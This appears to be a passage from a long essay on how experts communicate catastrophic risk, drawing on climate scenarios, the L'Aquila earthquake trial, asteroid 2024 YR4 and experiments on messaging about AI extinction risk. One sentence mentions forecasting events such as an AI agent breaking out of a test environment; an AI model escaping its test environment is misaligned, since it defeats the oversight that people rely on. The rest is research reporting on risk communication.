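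In May, President Trump posted that the UN's "TOP Climate Committee" had admitted that its projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" McSweeney and colleagues explain that the IPCC had made no such admission and hadn't created the scenario in question, but several news outlets repeated parts of the claim. In December, Trump said that a UN climate group had "debunked, withdrawn, and taken down" earlier climate science. Yandell (2026) reports in *Trump Incorrectly Claims ‘Extreme’ Climate Science Was ‘Debunked’* that this didn't happen.

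The old label probably made these claims easier to believe. Zeke Hausfather told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that it was "a reasonable criticism" that people had too often treated RCP8.5 as business as usual. He estimates that today's policies lead to about 1.7°C less warming than SSP5-8.5, and that real progress accounts for only about 0.7°C of the difference. The rest arises because the old scenario was never a likely starting point. If scientists had said so from the beginning, they could more easily have presented the 0.7°C as a success.

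High warming remains possible. The new high scenario projects warming of 2.6°C to 4.4°C in 2100, and temperatures keep rising after that. The most hopeful scenarios have also been dropped. Harvey (2026) quotes van Vuuren as saying "we are in a much worse situation than we were in 15 years ago".

Van Vuuren and colleagues don't give probabilities for the new scenarios, because the available methods require judgments the field doesn't share, and they call plausibility itself subjective. This is honest, but it leaves the public to guess the odds again. Roger Pielke, who co-wrote the 2022 letter, already complains in *Fool Us Once* (2026) that the new scenarios can be used to smuggle RCP8.5 back into the debate. A speaker who describes an AI catastrophe in detail can avoid much of this confusion by saying whether she expects that future or chose it because it is bad.

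### The reassurance at L'Aquila

By March 2009, small earthquakes had been shaking L'Aquila, in central Italy, for months. A local laboratory technician, Gioacchino Giuliani, was predicting a large one from measurements of radon gas, a method that scientists don't consider reliable. At least two of his predictions were false alarms, but they frightened people. Guido Bertolaso, the head of Italy's civil protection department, called its expert commission to a meeting in the city on 31 March. *Lessons of L'Aquila for Operational Earthquake Forecasting* (Jordan, 2013) describes a wiretap in which Bertolaso told a local official that "we want to reassure the public" and that the meeting was "more of a media operation".

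The commission correctly concluded that a series of small tremors was not a sure sign of a strong earthquake. But Bertolaso's deputy, Bernardo De Bernardinis, who wasn't a seismologist, falsely told the press that according to scientists there was "no danger, because there is an ongoing discharge of energy". Demichelis and Ongaro (2024) report in *Public understanding and scientific uncertainty* that he also advised people to go home and have a glass of wine.

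Late on 5 April a stronger tremor shook the city. Vincenzo Vittorini discussed with his wife and nine-year-old daughter whether to spend the night outside, as was the local custom. He remembered hearing from the authorities that each shock made a big one less likely, and he persuaded his family to stay in. A few hours later a magnitude 6.3 earthquake killed more than 300 people, including his wife and daughter.

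Jordan chaired an international commission that the Italian government set up afterwards. He thinks the tremors had raised the chance of a large earthquake perhaps 100-fold, but that the chance was still low. An alarm would have been over 100 times more likely to be false than right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance in a given week had risen from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 500. An official could truthfully have said that a disaster was 100 times more likely than usual or that there was a 99.8% chance of no disaster, and people needed to hear both.

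Demichelis and Ongaro doubt that absolute numbers alone would have helped. Psychologists have found that people tend to overweight a low probability but ignore it once it falls below some level. For rare disasters, a relative figure may therefore affect behaviour more, because it hides the base rate. A speaker who gives only the relative figure for that reason is persuading people while appearing to inform them. It's better to give both figures and say what people can do. At a risk of 1 in 500, evacuating the whole city would have been hard to justify, but a family in a fragile building might well have chosen to sleep in the car.

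### Convictions, acquittals and published probabilities

In October 2012 an Italian court sentenced De Bernardinis and six scientists to six years in prison for manslaughter. It blamed them for giving "incomplete, imprecise and contradictory information" about the danger of an earthquake. Many foreign reports wrongly said that it had punished scientists for failing to predict the earthquake, which nobody can do.

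Scientific American's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk* reports that appeal judges cleared the six scientists in November 2014 and reduced De Bernardinis's sentence to two years. People waiting outside shouted "shame". Italy's supreme court confirmed the acquittals a year later, according to INGV, the national geophysics institute. Physics Today's *Italian scientists acquitted in L'Aquila earthquake case* (2015) reports that the court upheld De Bernardinis's conviction.

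Jordan's commission thought that the authorities should have been publishing earthquake probabilities all along. In its summary, published by the Italian Department of Civil Protection (2009), the commission distinguished a prediction, a statement that an earthquake will or won't happen in a certain place and period, from a forecast, which gives a probability. It recommended that agencies publish short-term probabilities regularly, including in quiet periods. It also recommended that they avoid introducing new kinds of information during a crisis and decide in advance which probabilities trigger which alerts. Jordan wanted scientists to describe the hazard and officials to decide what to do about it, two jobs that had become confused at L'Aquila.

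Italy now has a system that calculates the chance of earthquakes over the coming week. It runs every midnight and after every shock of magnitude 3.5 or more, according to *Operational Earthquake Forecasting in Italy* (Spassiani, Falcone and colleagues, 2023).

In September 2016, a swarm of small earthquakes began near the southern end of California's San Andreas fault. The US Geological Survey put the chance of a magnitude 7 or larger earthquake on the fault in the next week at between 1 in 3,000 and 1 in 100, compared with about 1 in 6,000 in an ordinary week. San Bernardino briefly closed its city hall, which was vulnerable to earthquakes, and no large earthquake followed. The Survey could tell the public the usual risk, the raised risk, the uncertainty and the time span without having to promise that people were safe.

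### An asteroid with a 3% chance of hitting Earth

Astronomers use the Torino scale, which they adopted at a conference in Turin in 1999, to tell the public about the risk of asteroid impacts. It combines the chance of a collision within the next century and the energy the collision would release into one whole number from 0 to 10.

| Level | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | Almost no chance of a collision, or an object too small to do damage |
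| 1 | A routine discovery, with a collision extremely unlikely |
| 2 | A somewhat close pass, with a collision very unlikely |
| 3 | At least a 1% chance of local destruction |
| 4 | At least a 1% chance of regional devastation |
| 5–7 | A serious but uncertain threat of regional or global disaster |
| 8–10 | A certain collision, with local, regional or global effects |

A single number is easy to report, but it leaves out large differences in probability. Level 3 on the Torino scale, which rates the danger of asteroid and comet impacts, could describe a 2% chance of local destruction or a 60% chance. To prevent alarm, the official description of level 3 adds that new observations will most likely move the object to level 0.

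Astronomers discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 in December 2024. It was an estimated 40 to 90 metres across, big enough to devastate a city. By late January 2025 its chance of hitting Earth on 22 December 2032 had passed 1%. That put it at level 3 on the Torino scale, and the International Asteroid Warning Network issued a notice, as its rules require. NASA's estimate reached 2.3% on 7 February and 3.1% on 18 February, the highest ever for an object of that size or larger. It fell to 1.5% the next day, 0.28% the day after and 0.004% by 24 February. The European Space Agency's estimate peaked at 2.8%.

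Both agencies had warned that the estimated chance of impact would change. NASA said that other objects had risen on its risk list and dropped off as more data came in, and the European agency explained that the estimate often rises at first and then falls quickly.

The estimated chance of a collision can rise because better measurements narrow the range of places the asteroid could pass, while Earth still lies within that range. Suppose astronomers know only that an asteroid will cross a line 1,280,000 km long, with all points equally likely, and that Earth, about 12,800 km wide, is on the line. The chance of a collision is 1%. Better measurements then rule out half the line. If Earth is in that half, the chance drops to zero; otherwise it doubles to 2%. After another round, it is either zero or 4%. About a quarter of asteroids that start at 1% will therefore reach 4%, and most of those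 will still miss.

The average of the possible new estimates always equals the old one (half of 2% plus half of 0% is 1%). An astronomer can say that the figure will probably fall to zero, because a small chance of a large rise balances the large chance of a fall. But if she expects it to rise on average, today's figure is too low. An AI researcher who says "it's 5% now, but I expect to be at 20% in a year" is making this mistake, unless she also sees a good chance that her estimate will fall.

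NASA also compares each asteroid with the background risk on the Palermo scale. By the scale's formula, the chance that some other object with at least as much energy would hit Earth before the end of 2032 was about 4%. So even at its peak, 2024 YR4 was slightly less of a threat than all the asteroids that were not in the news. That comparison would have calmed many people, though a 4% background risk is also worrying.

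### Fear and something to do about it

Some people worry that talk of disaster makes audiences give up. Psychologists have tested frightening messages for decades, mostly about health. In *Effects of Fear and Specificity of Recommendation upon Attitudes and Behavior*, Leventhal, Singer and Jones (1965) gave Yale students booklets about tetanus, some much more frightening than others. The more frightening booklets made students more likely to say they would get vaccinated, but had little effect on how many did. A campus map showing the health centre, with a request to plan when to go, made a bigger difference. Of the about 30 students who got these instructions with a booklet, eight (28%) were vaccinated, compared with one (3%) of the about 30 who got only a booklet.

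A much larger analysis suggests that fear does have some effect. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 248 samples, with more than 27,000 people. On average, frightening messages moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour by a bit less than a third of a standard deviation. The effect was larger when the message also told people they could do something about the threat, and the analysis found no circumstances in which fear backfired.

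*Threatening communication* (Peters, Ruiter and Kok, 2013) covered only the few experiments that measured behaviour and separately varied the threat and people's ability to deal with it. In those experiments, a threat changed what people did only if they felt able to act. The two analyses differ on whether a threat works on its own, but both support pairing it with an action people can take.

Results for climate change are mixed. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 short interventions on about 59,000 people in 63 countries. A gloomy message increased people's willingness to share climate information on social media the most, by about 12%. But none of the interventions made people do more of a tedious task that paid for tree planting, and several made them do less.

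Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) say in *Reply to Bhowmik et al* that there is no strong evidence that discussing extreme risks causes fatalism, and that worry predicts support for climate action better than hope does. This correlation doesn't show that worry increases support, because people who already support action may read more about the dangers and worry more.

These experiments measure whether a message persuades people, not whether they understand the risk. A speaker who wants to inform should still say what people can do, because their decisions depend on it. But a tetanus injection protects the person who gets it, and nothing comparable protects one listener from a runaway AI. Voting, writing to a legislator or supporting research all work only if many others join in. If a speaker follows a warning about extinction with advice on learning to use chatbots, the advice doesn't address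 that risk.

### What doesn't carry over to AI

The asteroid agencies could say "wait for more data" because the data arrived within weeks and everybody accepted the calculations. They also had a long record of similar objects that turned out to be harmless. No comparable observation is about to settle the probability of extinction by AI, and little that happens by 2030 is likely to bring the sceptics and the worried experts into agreement. An AI expert who tells people that the estimates will change should therefore say what would change them, because she doesn't have the evidence that justified the astronomers' reassurance.

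Seismologists can also test their forecasts. Italy's system issues one every night, so after ten years Spassiani and colleagues could compare thousands of forecasts with the earthquakes that occurred. AI forecasters could do something similar for smaller events, such as another AI agent breaking out of a test environment, and publish the probabilities regularly so that the public gets used to them. But a good record on those events would be little evidence that their extinction forecasts are accurate, as Narayanan and Kapoor argued.

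A Torino scale for AI would be harder to defend. Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's chance of impact from its orbit and estimate its energy from its size and speed, but experts disagree about the probability of an AI disaster. The sceptics' 0.12% and Hubinger's figure of more than 10% would probably belong on different levels, and a single official-looking level would hide that disagreement.

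Experts on AI could easily make the same mistake as the officials at L'Aquila. Asked whether a big earthquake was coming, those officials calmed people with what sounded like a no. An expert who thinks extinction by AI is very unlikely will be tempted to do the same when an interviewer asks whether it will happen, and Jensen Huang went even further by saying "0% chance." It takes only a few seconds longer to say, "I think it's very unlikely, perhaps 1 in 1,000 this century, and here is what would make me raise that."

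## How listeners react to good news and bad news about AI

People who hear that extinction by AI is "very unlikely, perhaps 1 in 1,000 this century" have usually already heard other good and bad news about AI, which affects how the figure sounds to them. In the Aachen survey, members of the public who thought AI was risky also tended to think it wasn't very useful. A survey can't show whether one opinion causes the other, but researchers can test this by giving people news about only the risk or only the benefit and then asking about both.

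### Good news makes a technology seem safer

Long before today's chatbots, Alhakami and Slovic (1994) found in *A psychological study of the inverse relationship* that people who judge an activity or technology to be high in risk tend to judge it low in benefit, and that this tendency is linked to their overall feelings about it.

Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, point out that a very useful thing may be dangerous or safe, but a useless thing is unlikely to be very dangerous, because society would probably have banned it. They ran two experiments to see why people tend to think useful things are safe and useless things are dangerous.

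In one study, 54 Australian students rated the risks and benefits of 23 things, such as cars, pesticides and alcoholic drinks. Half of them had about five seconds for each rating, with a countdown on the screen. For a typical item, the correlation between judged risk and judged benefit was −0.37 among the hurried students and −0.12 among the others. That fits the idea that people rely on a general feeling when they have no time to think. An audience also has no time to think when the speaker moves on to the next slide.

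In the other experiment, just over 200 American students rated nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives, then read a short passage about each. Some read only that the risks were low. Their passage on nuclear power described a good safety record, government inspectors at every plant, and an accident at Three Mile Island that hadn't harmed anyone's health. On a ten-point scale, their average rating of nuclear power's risk fell from 7.48 to 6.61. Their average rating of its benefit rose from 5.25 to 6.02, even though the passage didn't mention any benefits.

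The passages moved the rating they targeted in the intended direction only half the time. When they did, the other rating moved the opposite way in 45% of cases.

The instructions also told the students that the technologies had other risks or benefits, which the passages wouldn't cover. As Grice would expect, that may well have stopped them from inferring that there was nothing else to say, but their impression of the risks still affected their impression of the benefits. A speaker who says she will cover only one side is being honest, but she should still expect to shift people's views on the other.

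Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the experiment on the passages with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. The table shows how much people changed their rating of the benefits after reading only about the risks, and their rating of the risks after reading only about the benefits.

| What people read | What they weren't told about | Average change in that rating (ten-point scale) |
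|---|---|---|
| The risk is high | Benefit | −1.01 |
| The risk is low | Benefit | +0.74 |
| The benefit is high | Risk | −0.62 |
| The benefit is low | Risk | −0.14 |

Only the last result went against the prediction. Learning that a technology isn't very useful didn't make people think it was more dangerous. Efendic and colleagues suggest that risks may provoke stronger feelings than benefits, or that people may sense that few things are both useless and dangerous. They caution that nobody has shown that feelings cause the link between perceived risk and perceived benefit. Some people may just hear "risky" as another word for "bad".

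If the same thing happens with AI, a speaker who starts with new cures will make the technology seem safer, and one who starts with the dangers will make the cures seem less valuable, probably by a larger amount. The instinct is especially misleading here, because the same abilities would produce both the cures and the disasters. Someone who becomes convinced that AI will soon cure most diseases has reason to think it will be powerful enough to do great harm, yet these experiments suggest that he will become less worried. It would help to tell the audience this directly and to give a separate figure for the danger.

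### Minor harms make a list sound milder

American drug advertisements often list side effects ranging from deadly to trivial. In *The unintended consequences of argument dilution in direct-to-consumer drug advertisements*, Niro Sivanathan and Hemant Kakkar (2017) found that people who heard about severe and minor side effects together judged the side effects less severe overall than people who heard only about the severe ones.

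This makes sense if people judge a list of harms by something like the average rather than the total. Suppose, with invented scores, that a stroke counts as 10 and a heart attack as 9, for a total of 19 and an average of 9.5. Adding a headache at 2 and a dry mouth at 1 raises the total to 22 but lowers the average to 5.5.

A speaker who puts spam, fake homework and human extinction on one slide could leave people less concerned about AI than if she had shown them extinction alone. If the inverse link between perceived risk and perceived benefit also applies, the longer list would make AI look both safer and more useful. The UK Supreme Court warned doctors against bombarding patients with technical information, and dilution of the serious risks gives speakers another reason to leave out harms that wouldn't affect anyone's decision. If the audience needs to hear about some minor harms, she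 can put them on a separate slide.

Benefits may work the same way. For example, listing tidier meeting notes alongside cancer drugs may make the drugs seem less impressive. This is a guess, because the experiments were about side effects.

### Articles that tell one side

An experiment in *Science Communication* (2025) tested longer messages about AI itself on 3,165 Americans, surveyed in May 2024. One group read only a short definition of AI. Another also read a mock news article of about 400 words called "The Benefits of AI: Better Lives for Us All", and a third read an equally long article about the risks. The two articles covered the same subjects. For example, the benefits article promised teaching tailored to each child, and the risks article warned that students might never learn to write.

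The bad news changed people's views about twice as much as the good news. On a seven-point scale of how AI would affect jobs, health care, safety, education and the quality of life, the positive article raised the average by 0.40 and the negative one lowered it by 0.80. On whether the benefits outweigh the risks, the positive article raised the average by 0.24 and the negative one lowered it by 0.67. (The published text gives the same two figures for support for developing AI further, so one pair may be a copying error.) The negative article also increased support for regulation and reduced people's trust that science solves more problems than it creates. The positive article had no detectable effect on either.

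The researchers tested only one article of each kind, and the gloomy one may have been better written or less familiar. The result therefore doesn't show that bad news is generally twice as powerful, or that a fair speaker should give two minutes of good news for each minute of bad. The researchers also removed anyone who spent under 30 seconds on the article, and they asked their questions immediately afterwards. A conference audience is less attentive and has longer to forget, so the effect may differ there.

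The experiment measured readers' opinions but not how accurate those opinions were. The two articles pushed readers in opposite directions, so at most one could have brought the average reader closer to the truth, and the results don't show which.

In a narrower experiment with a similar result, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025, *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*) showed 2,142 Americans either a positive or a negative account of AI's effects on the environment. The positive account made people more optimistic, less keen on regulation and more willing to subsidise AI.

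### Do extinction headlines crowd out present harms?

Some critics object to talk of extinction because they think it draws attention away from harms that AI is already causing. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) call this the Distraction Argument in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. As they reconstruct it, the argument is that talk of extinction attracts hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate the debate, allows companies to frame the discussion around future risks, and steers legislators towards future systems. The *Nature* editorial that Price criticises makes a similar argument.

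Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings about AI catastrophe draw the public's attention away from present harms. They ran three online experiments in February, May and June 2024 with 10,800 people in all, mostly Americans. One group read only about extinction and similar catastrophes, another only about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third only about benefits. Each of these groups saw five headlines with opening sentences, which ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the New York Times so that they would sound alike. A control group saw no headlines.

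The extinction headlines raised average belief that AI could cause such catastrophes by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. They didn't consistently reduce concern about present harms, and in the first experiment they increased it by 0.18.

The second experiment gave some support to the critics. People who had seen extinction headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and after they corrected for the number of tests, the result narrowly missed statistical significance. In the larger third experiment, people who had seen such headlines rated the impact 0.11 points higher, which is indistinguishable from no change. So there's little sign that people who read about extinction stop caring about fraud or bias. Participants in every group thought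 present harms more likely than catastrophes.

The experiment is hard to apply to a twenty-minute talk, because each group saw only one kind of headline and the researchers then asked about each kind of harm by name. A speaker who spends five minutes on extinction has five fewer for fraud, and her audience may never hear a question that reminds them of it. A survey of the public also can't test most of the Distraction Argument, which is about investors, executives and legislators. Swoboda and colleagues doubt the argument's claim about investment because they found no evidence that talk of extinction caused the boom. They think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the worry.

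Participants also rated how significant the impact of each outcome would be if it happened, and they scored the catastrophes about the same as the present harms and the benefits. The scale may explain this, since people who give job losses a 7 out of 10 have no way to say that the end of humanity would be a thousand times worse. But if some of them do see the two as comparable, they won't follow a speaker who multiplies a small probability by an enormous harm without explaining why the harm is so much larger.

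### Messages that give both sides

A few researchers have given people good and bad news about AI together. In March 2020, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues surveyed 1,936 American adults (*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, 2021). Some read a sentence saying AI could improve lives and solve many of the world's problems, some read that it brought many dangers and could end humanity, some read both in random order, and some read neither. Everyone then rated their support for AI from 0 to 4.

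Average support was 2.59 after the hopeful sentence, 2.55 after both, 2.50 after neither and 2.41 after the frightening one. Only the difference between the hopeful and frightening sentences was statistically significant, and it was small. Support among people who read both fell between those two, but it was too close to the other averages to show whether good and bad news cancel out.

Pictures made no clear difference on their own, but they did when they matched the words. Support was highest (2.70) among people who saw the hopeful sentence with images of the voice assistants Alexa and Siri, and lowest (2.22) among those who saw the frightening sentence with villains from the Terminator and Avengers films. A speaker who puts a red-eyed robot on her slide about extinction is therefore probably persuading her audience somewhat, whatever the text says.

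Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, tested a fuller mixed message on 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Each participant read either no statement or one of three statements by an invented politician about the effect of AI and automation on the economy. The optimist predicted new jobs and promised to promote the technology. The pessimist predicted fewer and worse jobs and promised to protect workers. The balanced politician said the future was uncertain, described both possibilities and promised both kinds of policy. The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between each group and the people who read no statement. Of the people who read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% were willing to sign a petition.

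| | Optimistic | Pessimistic | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants politicians to intervene | −2.6 | +6.7 | +4.0 |
| Mentions job losses as a reason | −2.9 | +12.1 | +5.5 |
| Willing to sign a petition | −3.0 | no clear change | −3.5 |

People given the balanced statement were closer to the pessimistic group than to the optimistic group in their views on whether politicians should intervene. This fits the evidence that bad news influences people more than good news, but the statement also included promises of two sets of policies, which may have made intervention seem more natural.

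The balanced statement also made people less willing to sign any petition, though almost all of the drop was for the optimistic one. A campaigner would count that as a failure, but someone who wants to inform people could see it as a sensible response, since a person who has just heard that nobody knows what will happen to jobs has less reason to sign a petition that assumes the answer.

The effects on policy views didn't last. Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, after an American election and the collapse of the German government, and found no differences between the groups. They cite earlier work in which the effects of messages that only bring a subject to mind wore off faster than those of messages that convey information. That's mildly encouraging for a speaker who gives people figures, but the participants had more help than an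 audience gets, because they had to answer questions about the statement correctly before they could continue the survey.

### Arguments with and without replies

Headlines and short statements can shift people's mood, but experts who speak about extinction usually give arguments. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes an informal poll of about 570 Americans over four rounds. Each person estimated the probability that advanced AI would cause human extinction or a substantial loss of human power, read one of eleven short arguments, rated how compelling it was, and estimated the probability again.

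In the first round, each argument came with a list of counterarguments. Afterwards 21 people lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 left it unchanged, although many of those who lowered it had called the argument fairly compelling. If people had been equally likely to raise or lower their estimate, a split at least that uneven would occur about once in 80 tries. When AI Impacts later removed the counterarguments, 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and the rest left it unchanged. The average estimate rose about 1.3 points from 24%.

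The counterarguments seem to have turned a small increase into a larger decrease. AI Impacts calls the poll small and scrappy, and one round had only 40 people. It also tested the versions with and without counterarguments in different rounds, so it didn't assign people to them at random.

One of the eleven arguments was a dummy, presented like the others as an argument that AI might threaten humanity. Its only claim was that AI might contribute a great deal to music production. It was among the worst at raising people's estimates, as it should have been, yet people rated it the third most compelling. All eleven arguments averaged between 2 and 3 out of 5. Speakers can therefore learn very little about whether listeners followed a talk from hearing that it was "very compelling".

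The real argument that did worst at raising estimates was the one from expert opinion, which told people that experts gave extinction a probability of, for example, 5%. Half the participants had started at 11% or higher, and a reader of the poll suggested that they may have lowered their estimates towards the experts' figure. A speaker who quotes the AI researchers' median of 5% to alarm people could therefore calm them instead. That might be a good result, but she should know what her audience believed beforehand.

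The counterarguments in the poll had no replies, and another comment on it proposed adding some. The Harvard event of March 2026 came closer to a format with replies. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising objections such as the idea that language models might understand human values better because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

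*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, by Kestin and Soares, compares the answers 89 people gave to the same survey before and after the event. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. That was a single step on the survey's scale, because people chose from ranges and those in the middle were 20 points wide. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of the 89 didn't change their answer.

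Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of the fifteen people who said they had heard or read only a little about the subject, nine (60%) raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it. The newcomers' confidence in their answers also rose the most, by 0.8 on a five-point scale, after about an hour with one speaker. The paper treats rising confidence as a sign that people had really updated their beliefs, but it could equally mean that they had heard one side put well and didn't know what an expert on the other side would have said.

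This was an unusual audience. They had chosen to attend a talk about a book with that title, and 93% of them already agreed that the risk of extinction should be a global priority, compared with 70% in a 2023 poll of American voters. The comparison leaves out forty people who completed the first survey but not the second, and some of them may have left unconvinced. There was no control group, so nobody can tell how much of the change came from answering the same question twice in a room where the speaker's view was obvious. The question also told people to assume that companies would develop AI "largely unimpeded by external intervention", so their answers weren't forecasts of what will happen. The speaker was also one of the two people who wrote the paper evaluating his talk.

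The main limitation for a speaker who wants to cover both risks and benefits is that Kestin's role was to give reasons to think AI is less dangerous than Soares believes, not to make the case for its benefits. People therefore heard much more about whether disaster is likely than about what they would give up to prevent it.

### What mobilises people and what informs them

Even if an hour on the risk of extinction can move an audience that already cares, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that it fails with everyone else. They say warnings of extinction don't mobilise people because we avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers unconnected to our own lives. They recommend talking about jobs and children instead. The lead writer works at the Seismic Foundation, which wants the public to put pressure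 on governments over AI.

In an October 2025 survey, 1,063 Americans saw 18 messages about AI, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time. Messages about jobs did best, followed closely by messages about children. Messages about extinction came last overall.

The method is good at separating messages that people would otherwise all rate 3 out of 5. But a forced ranking puts some message last even if all 18 would have worked. Each theme also had only three messages, so one badly received message about an AI therapist pulled down the average for mental health. More importantly, people in the test only chose among messages and did not have to act on them. In the experiment by Battiston and colleagues, over 40% of people said they would sign a petition, but about 3% did.

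Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct evidence that their three psychological mechanisms operate for AI. Their paper is from November 2025, ten months before Coxon's warning drew more than 150 million views. Viewing a warning is not political action, so this doesn't refute their argument, but it makes it harder to believe that people simply avoid the subject.

Even if they are right about what moves people, a speaker who wants to inform would have to reject part of their advice. They explain that people judge how common something is by how easily they can recall an example, so a vivid case makes a harm seem more common than it may be. Their examples are the suicides of teenagers whose deaths news reports linked to chatbots. They conclude that vivid stories of present harms are useful "regardless of how common they may be". That gives a campaign reason to tell such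 a story, but an expert explaining the risks has reason to say at the same time how common such cases are, or to admit that nobody knows.

Choosing a theme because it polls well can also mislead listeners. The plan is for anger about jobs and children to produce laws, such as compulsory safety tests, that also protect against catastrophe. But someone who believes that extinction is the greatest danger, and talks only about jobs because that gets more petitions signed, is leaving out what she considers the most important fact. Her listeners would judge the proposed law differently if they knew why she wanted it. This is close to what Rebecca Brown calls sneaky persuasion, even if everything she says about jobs is true.

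Experts can reasonably start with what people already care about. A parent who came to hear about chatbots and children should probably hear about them first, and most people can do more about their own child's use of a chatbot than about superintelligence. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) reports on research that tested ways of talking about AI on 8,255 Americans between 2022 and 2024. Such research can help a speaker decide how to open and which phrases people will understand, but not which facts the audience needs.

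### The test nobody has run

Nobody seems to have tested the kind of talk an AI expert would need to give, one that covers large benefits, ordinary harms and a disputed chance of extinction, with figures. Several studies have come close. The mixed message that Bingaman and colleagues used was two sentences long. The balanced politician's statement was longer, but it was about the economy and didn't mention extinction. Efendic and colleagues gave 192 people information about both the risks and the benefits of a technology, then left them out of the analysis because the condition couldn't test the inverse link. That was reasonable for a replication, but their answers would have been the most useful to a speaker covering both sides.

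All of these studies measured attitudes, estimates or willingness to act. Two touched on understanding. AI Impacts asked people whether they understood the argument they had read, and Battiston and colleagues used their questions to make sure people had read the statement carefully. But unlike Schwartz and Woloshin's work on the drug facts box, neither study tested which kind of message leaves people best informed.

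A similar trial for AI could randomly vary whether one twenty-minute talk presents the benefits or the harms first, and whether it adds a dozen minor harms to the major ones. The researchers would then ask listeners how many extra cancers AI found per 1,000 women, how widely informed estimates of extinction risk vary, and which claims rest on strong evidence. They would ask again two months later, because the effects on policy views had disappeared by then in the study of jobs. They could also ask how much listeners trusted the speaker, because people can remember the right figures without believing them.

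## Balance, trust and the speaker's own interests

Speakers who leave out doubts and drawbacks often fear that mentioning them will reduce the audience's trust or support. Researchers have tested both fears, mainly with messages about vaccines. Openness usually does little harm to trust and sometimes increases it, but it can reduce support.

### Five rules for informing people

Blastland, Freeman and colleagues wrote *Five rules for evidence communication* (2020) during the Covid pandemic, as advice for scientists who want to help people decide rather than win them over. They open by asking whether experts had always been explicit about unknowns, inconvenient data, conflicts of interest and their own values. The table shows how each rule might apply to AI.

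| Rule | In a talk on AI |
|---|---|
| Inform, not persuade | Set out the options the audience has and what each depends on, without steering people towards one |
| Offer balance, not false balance | Cover benefits and harms, and say where most of the evidence or most experts stand |
| Disclose uncertainties | "Informed estimates of the chance of extinction run from well under 1% to far above 10%" |
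| State evidence quality | "The breast screening result comes from a large randomised trial, and the extinction estimates are judgments" |
| Pre-empt misinformation | "The 19% gap in young people's employment doesn't mean that 19% of them lost their jobs" |

Pre-empting misinformation means correcting a false claim before people encounter it. Speakers can easily do this unfairly. A speaker worried about AI might correct the claim that extinction warnings are all marketing but not the claim that most AI researchers expect AI to kill them, and an optimistic speaker might do the opposite.

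### Testing the rules on vaccines and nuclear power

*Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence* (Kerr, Schneider and colleagues, 2022) reports two experiments that tested the rules. Three of the five people who wrote the rules also worked on the experiments, though the team registered its plans in advance.

In April 2021, researchers gave one of three texts to each of 2,928 British adults under 50 who hadn't yet had a Covid vaccine. The persuasive text, adapted from the NHS website, urged people to get vaccinated and described the vaccines simply as safe and effective. The balanced text presented vaccination as a personal choice. It gave the number of Covid cases in each arm of a typical trial and the frequency of common side effects, and said that nobody knew how long protection lasted. It also explained why regulators had moved so fast and stated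 that the vaccines don't alter DNA. A third group read the persuasive text with only one sentence changed for each rule.

The second experiment, with 1,034 British adults, was about whether to build a new nuclear power plant. The persuasive text drew on government policy papers and listed reliable low-carbon energy and 10,000 jobs as benefits. The balanced text also covered the high cost compared with renewables and the problem of storing waste. It gave cost ranges and described the job estimates as low quality.

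| Average trust, from 1 to 7 | Persuasive text | Balanced text |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccines: the information | 5.28 | 5.39 |
| Vaccines: the people who produced it | 5.16 | 5.28 |
| Nuclear power: the information | 4.70 | 4.92 |
| Nuclear power: the people who produced it | 4.35 | 4.63 |

The differences for vaccines were small enough to be due to chance, and the two groups were about equally willing to get vaccinated. For nuclear power, readers of the balanced text trusted the information more, by 0.17 standard deviations, and its producers more, by 0.20. These effects are small. A randomly chosen reader of the balanced text would be more trusting than a randomly chosen reader of the other text about 55 times in 100.

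People who read the persuasive text trusted it less than the other group trusted the balanced one, but they were significantly more in favour of building the plant. Nobody was asked about the plant before reading, so the experiment can't show whether the persuasive text raised support or the balanced one lowered it.

Kerr and colleagues also asked people their views on vaccines or nuclear power before giving them a text to read. In both experiments, readers with negative or neutral views trusted the balanced text more, and the doubters argued with it less in their heads. Keen supporters trusted both texts about equally, except that the 14% who were most enthusiastic about vaccines found the persuasive text slightly more trustworthy. The vaccine experiment probably found no overall difference in trust because most participants already thought the vaccines were safe and effective.

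The experiments can't separate the effects of the five rules, because each balanced text applied all of them at once. One rule may have produced all the benefit, or one may have done harm that the others offset. Claudia Schneider's earlier trials had found that the label "low quality" reduced trust, yet readers trusted the nuclear text more with such a label in it. It may matter that the label applied to one of several estimates and not the whole message.

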